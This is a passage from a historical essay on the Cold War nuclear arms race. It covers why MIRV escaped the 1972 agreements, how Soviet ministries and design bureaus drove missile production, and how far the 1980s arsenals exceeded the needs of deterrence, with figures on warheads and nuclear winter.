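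Leitenberg rejects York's conclusion even for MIRV. Officials were explicitly asking for multiple warheads while the satellite programs were still under way, and having a rocket stage that could release several satellites did not require anyone to deploy a weapon. Soviet engineers had released a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit for their early Venus probes, but this did not lead them to MIRV. "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons," he writes. The B-70 bomber also supports his distinction between development and deployment, because the government developed it but did not buy it.

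York was probably right that the concept would have appeared somewhere, since several groups thought of it at about the same time. Leitenberg has the better argument about deployment, because presidents and Congress had to fund it every year.

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, draws on interviews with many of the engineers and traces much of the work on missile guidance to Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Draper promoted guidance by gyroscopes and accelerometers when some physicists doubted that it could work over long distances. He found sponsors in the Air Force and the Navy and taught officers who later managed guidance programs. The laboratory told its sponsors what accuracy it could reach, the sponsors wrote that accuracy into their requirements, and the contracts paid for the next improvement.

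MacKenzie argues that accuracy improved steadily because people expected it to and paid for the work, rather than as technology's natural course, and that customers with other priorities got different equipment. Airlines, for example, bought laser gyroscopes that were less precise than the best mechanical ones but more reliable and cheaper to maintain.

Poseidon's history supports him. In 1969 Laird asked for money to improve the missile's accuracy but withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate, and Congress refused a second request the following year. The Navy also dropped a guidance system that would have corrected the missile's course by sighting a star. But Congress delayed greater accuracy for only a few years. In 1973 Schlesinger started new accuracy programs, and the Navy's next missile, Trident I, used star sighting.

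Other scholars think accuracy answered a real strategic need. In a Stimson Center volume on MIRVs, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long trace the American ability to destroy hardened targets to geopolitics. McNamara's planned force could do little against hardened silos, and a president who wanted to limit the damage to American cities, or to make threats on behalf of allies believable, needed greater accuracy. But the need depended on those aims, since assured destruction did not require such accuracy.

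### Why the 1972 agreements left MIRV out

The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, shortly before it opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1969 the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on a moratorium and on when the program would pass the "point of no return". Supporters of a ban thought time was short because each side could observe the other's missile tests from a distance but could not see how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, testified that checking would require inspectors to look inside the reentry vehicle or examine it at close range with something like X-rays. He doubted that either government would agree to that.

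In March 1970 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department member of the SALT delegation, wrote a paper supporting a ban. He predicted that the United States would have more than 7,000 warheads on Minuteman and Poseidon by 1976, and that the Soviets could catch up and aim some 3,300 warheads at hardened American targets by the end of the decade. He expected each side would then spend heavily to protect its forces "with no gain in security". The National Security Council discussed a ban a week later but, according to Burr, did not consider such arguments.

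Burr attributes the outcome to Nixon's and Kissinger's unwillingness to overrule Laird and the Joint Chiefs, who were determined to deploy MIRVs. Krepon adds that Nixon and Kissinger expected a furious reaction in Congress. Nixon needed the chiefs' support for any agreement, and he later won it partly by promising new weapons. That spring the American delegation offered a MIRV ban with on-site inspection, which the Soviets had long refused. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up with American technology.

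One of the two agreements of May 1972 restricted missile defenses so tightly that MIRVs were no longer needed to overwhelm them. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. *MIRV and ICBM Calculations* (Davis and Schilling, 1973) points out that the agreements failed to control qualitative improvements. As under McNamara's limit, the services could still add warheads and improve accuracy. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, recalled that officials never seriously considered giving up MIRV when the threat of Soviet defenses disappeared. They argued that the Soviets would not accept a ban because only the United States had tested the technology.

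### Soviet missiles and the warhead totals

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed ICBMs in about 1975, about four years later than American intelligence had predicted. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so they could carry more and heavier warheads. The SS-17 carried four warheads of 750 kilotons, the SS-19 carried six of 550 kilotons, and the largest missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten. A Minuteman III carried three of about 170 kilotons. Vladimir Chelomei's design bureau had started work on the SS-19 in 1966, before the first American MIRV test, but he may have decided on multiple warheads later.

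American analysts then underestimated how quickly Soviet accuracy would improve. In the autumn of 1977 the Soviets began testing a much better guidance system. Leitenberg reproduces estimates that the SS-18's CEP fell from 0.23 nautical miles to 0.14. With the illustrative lethal radius of 0.2 nautical miles, that improvement raises one warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 41 to 76 percent. The Soviets deployed 308 SS-18s. With ten warheads each, these could have delivered 3,080 warheads, more than the 2,108 needed to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos.

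This calculation caused the alarm about a "window of vulnerability" and became the main justification for two new American missiles, the MX and Trident II. Bunn and Tsipis, two arms control researchers, argued that such simple calculations ignored the large uncertainties in any attack. One warhead's explosion could destroy the next before it arrived, and no one had fired hundreds of missiles at once or along the routes they would take in a war. The same uncertainties that made a cautious American planner fear an attack would have made a cautious Soviet planner doubt that it would work. American submarines would have survived in any case.

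The Soviets also put MIRVs on shorter-range missiles. By 1983 they had more than 300 SS-20s, each with three warheads, facing mainly Western Europe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020).

This table shows how many warheads each missile force could aim at separate targets, so the three clustered warheads on a Polaris count as one. The later American totals are based on an assumed three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and ten on each of 496 Poseidons. The table excludes bombers.

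| Force | Before MIRV | After MIRV |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs | 1,054 (1969) | about 2,150 (late 1970s) |
| American submarine missiles | 656 (1969) | about 5,100 (late 1970s) |
| Soviet ICBMs | about 1,575 (1974) | 7,154 (1985) |

The Soviet figure for 1985 comes from Norris and Cochran. The Soviet force had fewer ICBMs that year than in 1974. Both countries had accepted limits on launchers, but the three forces together could now attack more than four times as many targets.

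When Kissinger was secretary of state, a reporter asked him whether he was sorry about MIRV. He replied that he wished he had "thought through the implications of the MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 2010 the Pentagon decided to reduce every Minuteman III to a single warhead. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) quotes the Pentagon's reason, which was to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first".

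## The Soviet General Staff, ministries and design bureaus, 1945–1985

American planners knew how many SS-18s and SS-19s the Soviet Union had, but not who had wanted them or why. Some of the best evidence comes from interviews that John Hines, a former U.S. Army officer and government analyst, began in 1990 with retired Soviet generals, missile engineers and Communist Party officials. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) concluded that the industrialists who made Soviet weapons had more influence than the General Staff over how many were built.

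### From proposal to production

A new missile often began as a proposal from a design bureau, which developed and tested prototypes for one of the industrial ministries. The Military-Industrial Commission, a state body that coordinated those ministries, carried out preliminary studies, decided how many missiles the forces required and chose the factories. Officials in the Defense Industry Department of the party's Central Committee had the most influence over whether to buy a missile. Until 1976 the General Staff also had a directorate that recommended programs, divided money among the services and placed orders.

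The Defense Council, a group of eight to ten senior leaders, formally approved the major decisions. It met about three times a year, and a few officials had usually settled the decisions beforehand. Missile proposals went first to a special commission that Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, officially chaired. His deputy there was Dmitri Ustinov, who had managed arms production since the Second World War and was now the Central Committee's secretary for the defense industry. The other members included the defense minister, the ministers who ran the arms industries and the leading designers. Hines compares the commission to an industry lobby in which the petitioners and the decision makers were on the same side.

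The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could overrule any of these people but rarely did after Brezhnev fell seriously ill in 1976. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the General Staff, complained that the Politburo's aging members spent their meetings approving decisions they had not examined.

### Who could question a requirement

Even senior politicians knew little about the nuclear forces. Among them, according to Boston Review, only the general secretary and Ustinov knew the details in the early 1980s, even after Mikhail Gorbachev had joined the Politburo's inner circle.

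The Soviet Union had capable analysts, but they worked for organizations with a stake in their conclusions. The leading institute for evaluating missiles belonged to the ministry that built them. The rocket forces and military intelligence had their own institutes, and the Central Committee relied on the Military-Industrial Commission for technical advice. Soviet political leaders had no civilian staff like McNamara's to scrutinize requests from the services and designers.

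In the early 1970s Vitalii Tsygichko, who ran a modeling department at the military intelligence institute, simulated a nuclear war in Europe. He and his colleagues found that using even 2 percent of the available weapons would halt operations for two days, while using 20 to 25 percent would destroy the armies and cause an ecological disaster. The General Staff accepted the findings, which undermined the case for new short- and medium-range nuclear weapons. By Tsygichko's account, the Central Committee rejected the findings and ordered the weapons anyway.

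Exaggerated estimates of enemy strength met less resistance. Around 1971 Sergei Blagovolin, then just out of university, worked on a study that estimated the United States could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilizing. He told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995) that officials used the estimate to justify Soviet programs through the 1970s and 1980s.

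Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who headed the Academy of Sciences, came closest to being an independent adviser. Georgy Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, credited him with almost single-handedly stopping plans for a large missile defense system. But Keldysh's influence depended on Brezhnev's trust.

### Korolev, Yangel and Chelomei

Sergei Korolev's R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, made a poor weapon because crews needed hours to prepare it. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful. Mikhail Yangel, who ran a rival bureau, chose fuels that could stay in a missile longer. In October 1960 a prototype of his first ICBM exploded on the launch pad, killing the commander of the rocket forces and dozens of others, but the missile entered service the next year.

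Vladimir Chelomei designed naval cruise missiles before he turned to ICBMs, and he hired the son of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev as an engineer. In the 1960s he won the order for a light ICBM, the SS-11, which became the most numerous Soviet model, while Yangel built the heavy SS-9. After Khrushchev lost power in 1964 and Korolev died in 1966, Yangel and Chelomei competed to build the next generation of ICBMs.

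By mid-1969 both Chelomei and Yangel had a missile design with multiple warheads ready for production. Chelomei's SS-19 carried more warheads, but Yangel's SS-17 was better protected against a nuclear attack. Protection mattered because Soviet silos could withstand only about 28 pounds per square inch, a tenth of what Minuteman silos could, and the defense minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, and the chief designers had concluded that the Soviet Union could not fire back before American warheads landed.

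In July 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 to 60 officials, officers and designers near Yalta to settle the dispute between Chelomei and Yangel. Grechko and most of the officers supported Chelomei. Grechko, who had commanded cavalry in the Second World War, expected to use Soviet missiles before the enemy could fire, so he wanted to spend money on as many missiles as possible rather than on stronger silos. Keldysh, Ustinov and most of the chief designers supported Yangel. Keldysh argued that the Soviet Union needed missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, because these would deter the Americans from striking first.

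Brezhnev asked Ustinov and Keldysh to draft a compromise. They adopted Keldysh's doctrine and put both missiles into production. The doctrine was a strategic choice that made the Soviet force better able to retaliate. Producing the second missile was an expensive way to settle the dispute, and Soviet specialists later told Hines that it was militarily unnecessary. Eisenhower had similarly settled rivalries between the American services by funding both sides.

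Grechko tried to delay the decision even then. When a Central Committee official came to his country house for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours. Hines reports that he also diluted or postponed other programs the Politburo supported. His evasions come close to failing this report's test of loyalty.

### A second weapons laboratory

The nuclear ministry set up a similar competition in warhead design. In 1955 it opened a second laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals, with scientists from the first, Arzamas-16. The new site was farther from the western border, so it was safer in a war. Officials also wanted a rival for Arzamas-16, much as Livermore's sponsors had wanted one for Los Alamos.

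The two laboratories duplicated each other's work. In 1962 both had similar powerful bombs ready to test. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer at Arzamas-16, thought one test was enough and that fallout from a second would kill people for nothing. He later recalled telephoning Khrushchev to ask him to stop the second test, but the ministry exploded both bombs.

### Missiles the military had not ordered

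When Grechko died in the spring of 1976, Ustinov became defense minister. With his approval, the directorate that placed weapons orders left the General Staff, and the Military-Industrial Commission began receiving money directly, so the services had to ask it or the ministry for funds. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, recalled that Grechko had refused weapons that were not ready, while Ustinov scolded the industrialists and then gave in. General Makhmut Gareev, another senior staff officer, said the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

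Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Central Committee's Defense Industry Department, recalled that the factory director Aleksandr Makarov once asked Ustinov to buy a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them. "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" Makarov replied, and Ustinov took the missiles. Kataev also recalled that the navy sometimes had enough strategic missiles for four, five or eight full loads per submarine, when one and a half would have been plenty. When he reported waste to his superiors, they told him not to concern himself with it.

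The number of missile types grew too. Nikolai Kravets, a retired rocket forces general, said the Soviet Union once had as many as 12 kinds of ICBM in service, because competing designs usually all went into production after testing. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who led the rocket forces' science committee, proposed cutting the number to two or three. Ustinov refused because he feared it would cause unemployment.

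Missiles stored without a silo or submarine did not add to the force on alert, so these stories are better evidence of waste than of how the number of deployed warheads grew. Factory managers also resisted new technology that would interrupt production, and the Soviet Union often made up for American technical advances by building more weapons.

Officers did not always want a smaller force. Grechko wanted as many missiles as he could get. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, argued that the military should decide which weapons to buy and how many, while Ustinov left these decisions to the Defense Council and the industrialists. Ogarkov lost his post in 1984. Hines attributes his removal to this dispute, but *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an American study, says he had pressed too hard for more military spending. Both may be true, since he wanted better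 weapons as well as the power to choose them.

### The SS-20

In March 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brezhnev made the decision on the advice of Ustinov, the leading figure of the arms industry, while Akhromeyev, a military officer, advised against it.

The magazine gives no source for Akhromeyev's objection, and the dates cast some doubt on it. The first missiles went into service shortly before Ustinov became defense minister, and Akhromeyev did not take charge of the General Staff's operations directorate until 1977. He may have objected from a more junior position, or to the later expansion of the force.

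The Soviet military had sound reasons to replace its older missiles aimed at Europe, which were inaccurate and slow to launch. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* reports that Kalashnikov saw the SS-20 as a replacement for them and a chance to make a mobile missile from part of an existing ICBM design. The General Staff then built a strategy around the new weapon. General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeyev, told Hines and colleagues that the SS-20 let planners consider a conventional offensive deep into Western Europe, since NATO might now hesitate to use nuclear weapons first. Danilevich, who directed the work on that strategy, said that under Ustinov strategic objectives often followed from the available weapons.

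Danilevich also admitted that the planners had not foreseen some of the consequences of the SS-20. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. The faster ones could hit targets in the Soviet Union in six to eight minutes, so the SS-20 had increased the threat of the surprise attack that Soviet generals feared most.

### Fear of an American first strike

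During an exercise in 1972, officers briefed Brezhnev on an imagined American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button to launch a practice missile, and asked Grechko whether it was definitely an exercise.

Almost everyone Hines interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. One reason was that Soviet analysts thought Minuteman silos were much more vulnerable than the Americans did. The Soviets calculated damage from bombs exploding on the ground, which they considered the best way to destroy silos, while American analysts assumed explosions in the air. The Soviets concluded that nobody would build such vulnerable missiles except to fire them first. They also estimated that by the early 1980s better accuracy and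 other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal. Many concluded that the Soviet Union would be safe only if it was ahead of the United States.

The same fear led them to plan for preemption, which meant striking an enemy who was about to launch. Soviet officers distinguished this from starting a nuclear war. They remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and in the 1960s they doubted that enough of their missiles would survive to retaliate. But in 1968 a Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by attacking first. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, write that preemption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. They add that inside knowledge of the American war plan might not have reassured the Soviet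 generals, because it also included a preemptive option.

### What the interviews can prove

Hines looked for documents to confirm these accounts, but Soviet records after 1963 were almost entirely closed to him. He asked his subjects the same questions, interviewed them separately when he could, and returned to several over the years. His account of Soviet doctrine also matches lectures from the General Staff academy in the 1970s. The thesis and the Pentagon contractor study he led draw on the same interviews, so they do not confirm each other.

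The witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Retired generals could blame industry for an arms race their country had lost, and they looked better if they described their own plans as defensive. Grechko, Ustinov and the three leading missile designers were dead and could not reply. The most persuasive testimony about industry comes from men who had worked on the industrial side, such as Kataev, because it reflects badly on their own organizations.

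The interviews are good evidence that Soviet officials feared a first strike and that factories delivered unwanted missiles, but weaker evidence of how much each contributed to the size of the arsenal. Hines argues that the buildup would have continued at much the same pace whatever the Americans did, yet many of his witnesses said they had sought superiority because they feared falling behind. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the contractor study, was not persuaded that industry had set the level of Soviet forces.

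### Comparison with the United States

| Pressure or check | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Competing designers | Thor and Jupiter; Los Alamos and Livermore | SS-17 and SS-19; Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 |
| Inflated estimates of the enemy | Bomber and missile gaps | American industrial mobilization |
| Planning for preemption | Options in the SIOP | An option until 1980 |
| Legislators defending weapons | Congress and the B-70 | None with independent power |
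| Public alarm | Missile gap in the 1960 election | None |
| Civilian review of requirements | McNamara's analysts | No equivalent staff |

Congress, open budgets and election campaigns helped American programs survive, but they also restrained some weapons, as when Congress refused to fund more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union built an even larger arsenal without them. A Soviet factory director needed to persuade only a few officials in private, and no opposing senator or newspaper could question the purpose of the missiles.

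### The cost

Official Soviet figures also understated military spending. The published defense budget stood at about 20 billion rubles until 1989, when Gorbachev announced that it was 77 billion. In the early 1970s the CIA estimated that the military took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet output. In 1976 it raised the estimate to 11 to 13 percent, mainly because it had learned that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had assumed. By the mid-1980s its estimate was 15 to 17 percent, and some outside economists and Soviet officials later put the share at 20 to 25 percent. The American share in those years was about 6 percent.

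These figures cover all the armed forces, and nuclear weapons were only part of the spending. Blagovolin helped to reassess American mobilization and the cost of the arms race in the 1980s. He and his colleagues concluded that by building such an enormous arms industry, the Soviet Union had made its own enemies and helped to ruin its economy.

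## The arsenals of the 1980s measured against the needs of deterrence

Blagovolin and his colleagues judged the Soviet arms industry by its effect on the country's economy. Whether either nuclear arsenal was larger than necessary is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the weapons were for, such as deterring an attack on one's own cities. To estimate the excess, an analyst chooses a criterion for how many warheads must reach their targets to serve that purpose, then compares that number with an estimate of how many would survive a first strike and arrive. Survivors matter more than the total because an attacker has to fear only the weapons that can still be used to retaliate.

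### An American example

Most of the inputs for an American example come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1987), a study for the House Committee on Armed Services. It counts 12,313 American strategic warheads. In the example, the Soviet Union attacks in peacetime without warning, which most analysts thought the least likely way for a war to begin.

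The Congressional Budget Office judged that accurate Soviet missiles could in theory destroy nearly all of the American silos, so the example counts no surviving ICBMs. The office estimated that 66 percent of the submarine missiles were at sea on an ordinary day, and assumed that the Soviets would sink every submarine in port and none at sea. About 30 percent of the bombers were on alert, and the office expected nearly all of these to escape.

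The Pentagon keeps the actual rates of failure and loss in flight secret, so the estimates here assume that 80 percent of surviving submarine warheads and 50 percent of surviving bomber weapons arrive. The bomber figure is deliberately low. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) cites an estimated loss rate of 3 percent for American bombers over North Vietnam in 1972, but Soviet defenses were much larger, with about 10,000 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles.

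| Force in 1987 | Warheads | Share surviving | Survivors | Share arriving | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 2,289 | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Submarine missiles | 5,632 | 66% | 3,717 | 80% | 2,974 |
| Bombers | 4,392 | 30% | 1,318 | 50% | 659 |
| Total | 12,313 | | 5,035 | | 3,633 |

The example's number of surviving warheads is plausible. The 1978 paper projected that 6,452 would survive a surprise attack in the mid-1980s, but 968 of these were ICBM warheads, which the example leaves out. The Congressional Budget Office expected about 8,500 to survive in 1987 if there was warning of the attack, so about 4,250 would have reached their targets even if only half had arrived.

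Most of these warheads were small, however. The radius of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area with the yield to the power of two-thirds, so analysts count a warhead of *Y* megatons as *Y*^(2/3) equivalent megatons. A 40-kiloton Poseidon warhead counts as 0.12, a 100-kiloton Trident warhead as 0.22 and a typical 200-kiloton bomber weapon as 0.34. Together the 3,633 warheads total about 730 equivalent megatons.

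### The yardsticks compared

In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, who had left the government, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that strategists had lost touch with how political leaders think. A leader would regard a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of his cities as a catastrophic blunder, ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history", and a hundred on a hundred cities as unthinkable. This suggests a yardstick for deterrence of ten warheads, or a hundred on a generous estimate.

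The Navy's concept of finite deterrence, from about 1960, covered 232 targets. Delivering one 600-kiloton Polaris warhead to each would take 165 equivalent megatons. McNamara's 1968 criterion, the ability to destroy a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, required about 200 one-megaton warheads, or 400 with the margin his analysts added.

A counterforce plan covering all Soviet forces has to begin with the ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 1,418 of them in 1987, about 1,318 in silos. At two warheads per silo, the number the 1978 paper assumed for a Soviet attack on American silos, the silos would require 2,636 warheads. Airfields, submarine bases, headquarters and mobile missiles would require more. The submarine warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy silos, so only the 659 bomber weapons could be used against them.

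| Yardstick | Warheads that must arrive | Warheads arriving for each one required | Equivalent megatons arriving for each one required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy, ten cities | 10 | 363 | 73 |
| Bundy, a hundred cities | 100 | 36 | 7.3 |
| Navy's finite deterrence | 232 | 16 | 4.4 |
| McNamara's 1968 criterion | 200 | 18 | 3.7 |
| McNamara's criterion with the analysts' margin | 400 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Counterforce, silos only | 2,636 | 0.25 | not comparable |

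The same force was hundreds of times larger than Bundy's yardstick required and a quarter of what the counterforce plan required.

The true ratio for McNamara's criterion probably lies between the two columns. Equivalent megatons are a fair measure of the damage warheads can do to population, but they understate the damage small warheads can do to factories. The 1978 paper estimated that 1,000 Poseidon warheads, totaling about 120 equivalent megatons, could destroy about 75 percent of Soviet industrial targets. McNamara's analysts had calculated that this would take almost 400 one-megaton warheads.

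Even the lowest of these ratios understates the excess, because it assumes the worst kind of attack. The submarines alone would have delivered about 500 equivalent megatons, more than McNamara's analysts asked for even with their margin included. By that standard the country did not need the ICBMs, the bombers or the roughly 11,000 warheads stockpiled outside the strategic force. The Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1983), an earlier study with the same title, states that by the measure of destroying cities and industry, both superpowers had "many times the needed numbers of nuclear warheads".

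Counterforce targeting set no such limit on the number of warheads needed. By the mid-1970s planners had identified about 25,000 potential targets in the Soviet Union, and by 1983 some estimates exceeded 40,000. One warhead could cover several targets, but nobody proposed an arsenal large enough for the whole list. The Congressional Budget Office reported that analysts disagreed about why the list had grown. Some thought it had grown mainly because the United States had more warheads to assign, as bootstrapping would predict, while others attributed the growth to a strategy that now targeted the Soviet military as well as Soviet cities.

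Hedging could also make a force large even when its purpose was modest. The 1978 paper described an option called finite deterrence, based on a "well-hedged" threat to Soviet cities. It would have added about 20 Trident submarines and 3,000 cruise missiles to the existing Minuteman missiles. With eight warheads on each submarine missile, the submarines and cruise missiles alone would have carried about 6,800 warheads. The office estimated the cost through 2000 at $111 billion, compared with $136 billion for a force with mobile MX missiles that could destroy silos within minutes.

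### What smaller arsenals suggest

Britain and France each had roughly 300 to 500 warheads in the mid-1980s, and China had a few hundred at most. The National Academy of Sciences cautions that such figures are estimates and that sources frequently disagree. Britain kept at least one submarine at sea, armed with 16 missiles, and its planners long judged the force by whether it could destroy Moscow. French strategists reasoned that France needed only to threaten an attacker with more damage than conquering France was worth.

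Nobody attacked any of the three countries with small arsenals, but this is only limited evidence that such arsenals were enough to deter an attack, because Britain and France also had the American guarantee. A Soviet planner could not have been sure that the United States would stay out of a war in Western Europe.

China is a better test. It had broken with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and had no nuclear ally when the two countries fought on their border in 1969. It had at most a few dozen warheads and almost no means of reaching Moscow. Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out. This restraint fits Bundy's view of how leaders think, although Soviet leaders had other reasons for it, including the prospect of a long land war with a very populous country.

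### Smoke and climate

Smaller arsenals might also have been safer for the states that owned them. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block most sunlight for weeks. After a war of several thousand megatons, land temperatures might fall to between −15 and −25°C. They thought as little as 100 megatons on city centers might cause months of freezing weather, even in summer. If they were right, a country that launched a large attack on cities could ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back. Sagan argued for cutting both arsenals below a threshold he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

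The first calculations of nuclear winter used a simple model without winds or oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder effects, which some called a nuclear autumn. They still expected summer temperatures across the northern continents to fall by around ten degrees. In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues ran a modern climate model with 150 million tons of soot in the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the soot cooled the world by an average of 7 to 8°C, and much of the cooling lasted for a decade. In 2022 a group led by Lili Xia estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

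Researchers today disagree more about how much soot to put into the climate models than about the models themselves. The result depends on how many warheads hit cities, how much material burns, how much of the smoke is black soot, and whether it rises above the rain clouds, which would otherwise wash it out. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons and found that little soot would rise high enough to matter. Robock and his colleagues objected that the team had modeled an area with too little to burn. In 2020 a Livermore team varied the amount of fuel and found that it largely decided the outcome, because only dense cities could send smoke into the stratosphere.

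The uncertainty remains. In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a report ordered by Congress that identified gaps in knowledge at each step from the explosions to the effects on ecosystems and society. A crop study led by Yuning Shi that year estimated that about 165 million tons of soot would cut the world's maize harvest by 80 percent, but it assumed that amount of soot rather than estimating how much a war would produce. The United Nations has appointed 21 scientists to a panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027.

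The skeptical climate results mostly concern small regional wars. They offer little reassurance about an attack with thousands of larger warheads, many of them on or near cities, which either arsenal of the 1980s could have delivered. But climate research cannot be used to determine how many weapons deterrence requires. It can help estimate the most that a country could use without grave harm to itself, though nobody can yet put a firm number on that.

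### The case for large forces

Defenders of the large arsenals say they should not be judged only by the needs of retaliation. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a force able to survive an attack is harder to build and keep than most theorists assumed, so states had good reason to keep competing after they had enough weapons to destroy each other's cities.

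The Congressional Budget Office said that deterring a conventional attack on allies was harder than deterring a nuclear attack on the United States. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, which relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if its armies were losing. That threat was easier to believe if the United States could destroy much of the Soviet force before it was launched. GAO found that Carter's 1980 strategy required the forces to stay ready over a protracted conflict and strike precisely.

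RAND analysts had proposed a cheaper way to make the American promise to defend Europe believable. Friedman and colleagues recount that the analysts saw American troops there as a tripwire, since a president could hardly ignore the deaths of thousands of his own soldiers. By the 1980s the United States also could not gain a nuclear advantage. It had about 1,200 ICBM warheads that could destroy hardened targets, fewer than one for each Soviet silo. An American ability to win a nuclear war was therefore not what deterred a Soviet invasion by then.

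If deterrence failed, a president would want to limit the damage by destroying as many Soviet weapons as possible. Gavin (2019), in *Rethinking the Bomb*, reports research by Austin Long and Brendan Green showing that the United States invested heavily in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, which were supposed to survive an attack. If the tracking worked, more accurate warheads could have saved many American lives.

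Even if an American first strike in 1987 had destroyed 99 percent of the Soviet Union's 10,792 strategic warheads, about 108 would have remained, slightly more than the number Bundy called unthinkable. The attack would have faced the same uncertainties as a Soviet attack on American silos, and Leitenberg points out that an enemy might also launch before the attack lands. The Congressional Budget Office thought that Soviet leaders would probably launch their remaining ICBMs if they learned that American missiles were on their way.

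Before Polaris went to sea in 1960, most American long-range weapons depended on bombers at a limited number of airfields. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND warned that a surprise attack might destroy them, and a large force was some insurance against that. This argument for a large force is much weaker for the United States in the 1980s, when most of its missile submarines were at sea.

The case for excess warheads is stronger for the Soviet Union. More than 60 percent of Soviet strategic warheads were on ICBMs, nearly all in fixed silos. According to Gavin, Soviet leaders doubted that they could keep a secure retaliatory force indefinitely, whatever they spent on it. Some Soviet excess was therefore a reasonable response to American counterforce, though mobile missiles and quieter submarines were a better response than more warheads in silos.

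In 1987 the Congressional Budget Office described general agreement that the United States needed rough parity with the Soviet Union to avoid looking weak. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig goes further and argues that nuclear superiority gives a state more resolve in a crisis, because the state expects to suffer less in a war.

*Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, a critique by Air Force major McGinnis-Welsh, collects the evidence against the claim that nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in crises. David Logan reanalyzed the data on crises with better measures of superiority and found that superiority made no significant difference to who prevailed. McGinnis-Welsh also points out that an advantage can frighten an opponent only if both sides recognize it, and American estimates of Soviet ICBMs were often wrong. Robert Jervis argued that the ability to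 destroy the other side's cities is absolute, so a state that has it gains nothing by having more weapons than its rival. Crises are few and differ in many ways, so the statistics cannot exclude a small effect, but they do not support buying thousands of warheads to obtain one.

### Where the dispute lies

Both camps accept that retaliation alone required much less. Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons made deterrence easy, called American estimates of what it required "absurdly high". In 2003, RAND analysts wrote that even a far smaller American force was larger than retaliation required and seemed best suited to a preemptive attack on Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. Gavin treats this excess as evidence of a purpose beyond retaliation. He argues that the United States, which faced almost no danger of invasion, consistently used nuclear weapons to escape vulnerability and preserve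 its freedom of action.

Critics and supporters disagreed about whether that purpose was attainable and worth its risks. Critics told the Congressional Budget Office that aiming at the other side's forces made weapons requirements "self-perpetuating", since the Soviets would have hundreds of mobile missiles by the time the Americans could destroy their silos. Supporters replied that the Soviets would build accurate weapons whether or not the United States held back.

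Even if the supporters were right, their argument justifies particular weapons better than it justifies the total number of warheads. Of the 8,500 strategic warheads that the office expected to survive an attack with warning in 1987, about 5,600 had little ability to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. Those 5,600 could still hit airfields, depots and factories, but they were far more than the United States needed to devastate Soviet cities.

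## Gorbachev, the General Staff and the reductions of 1985–1992

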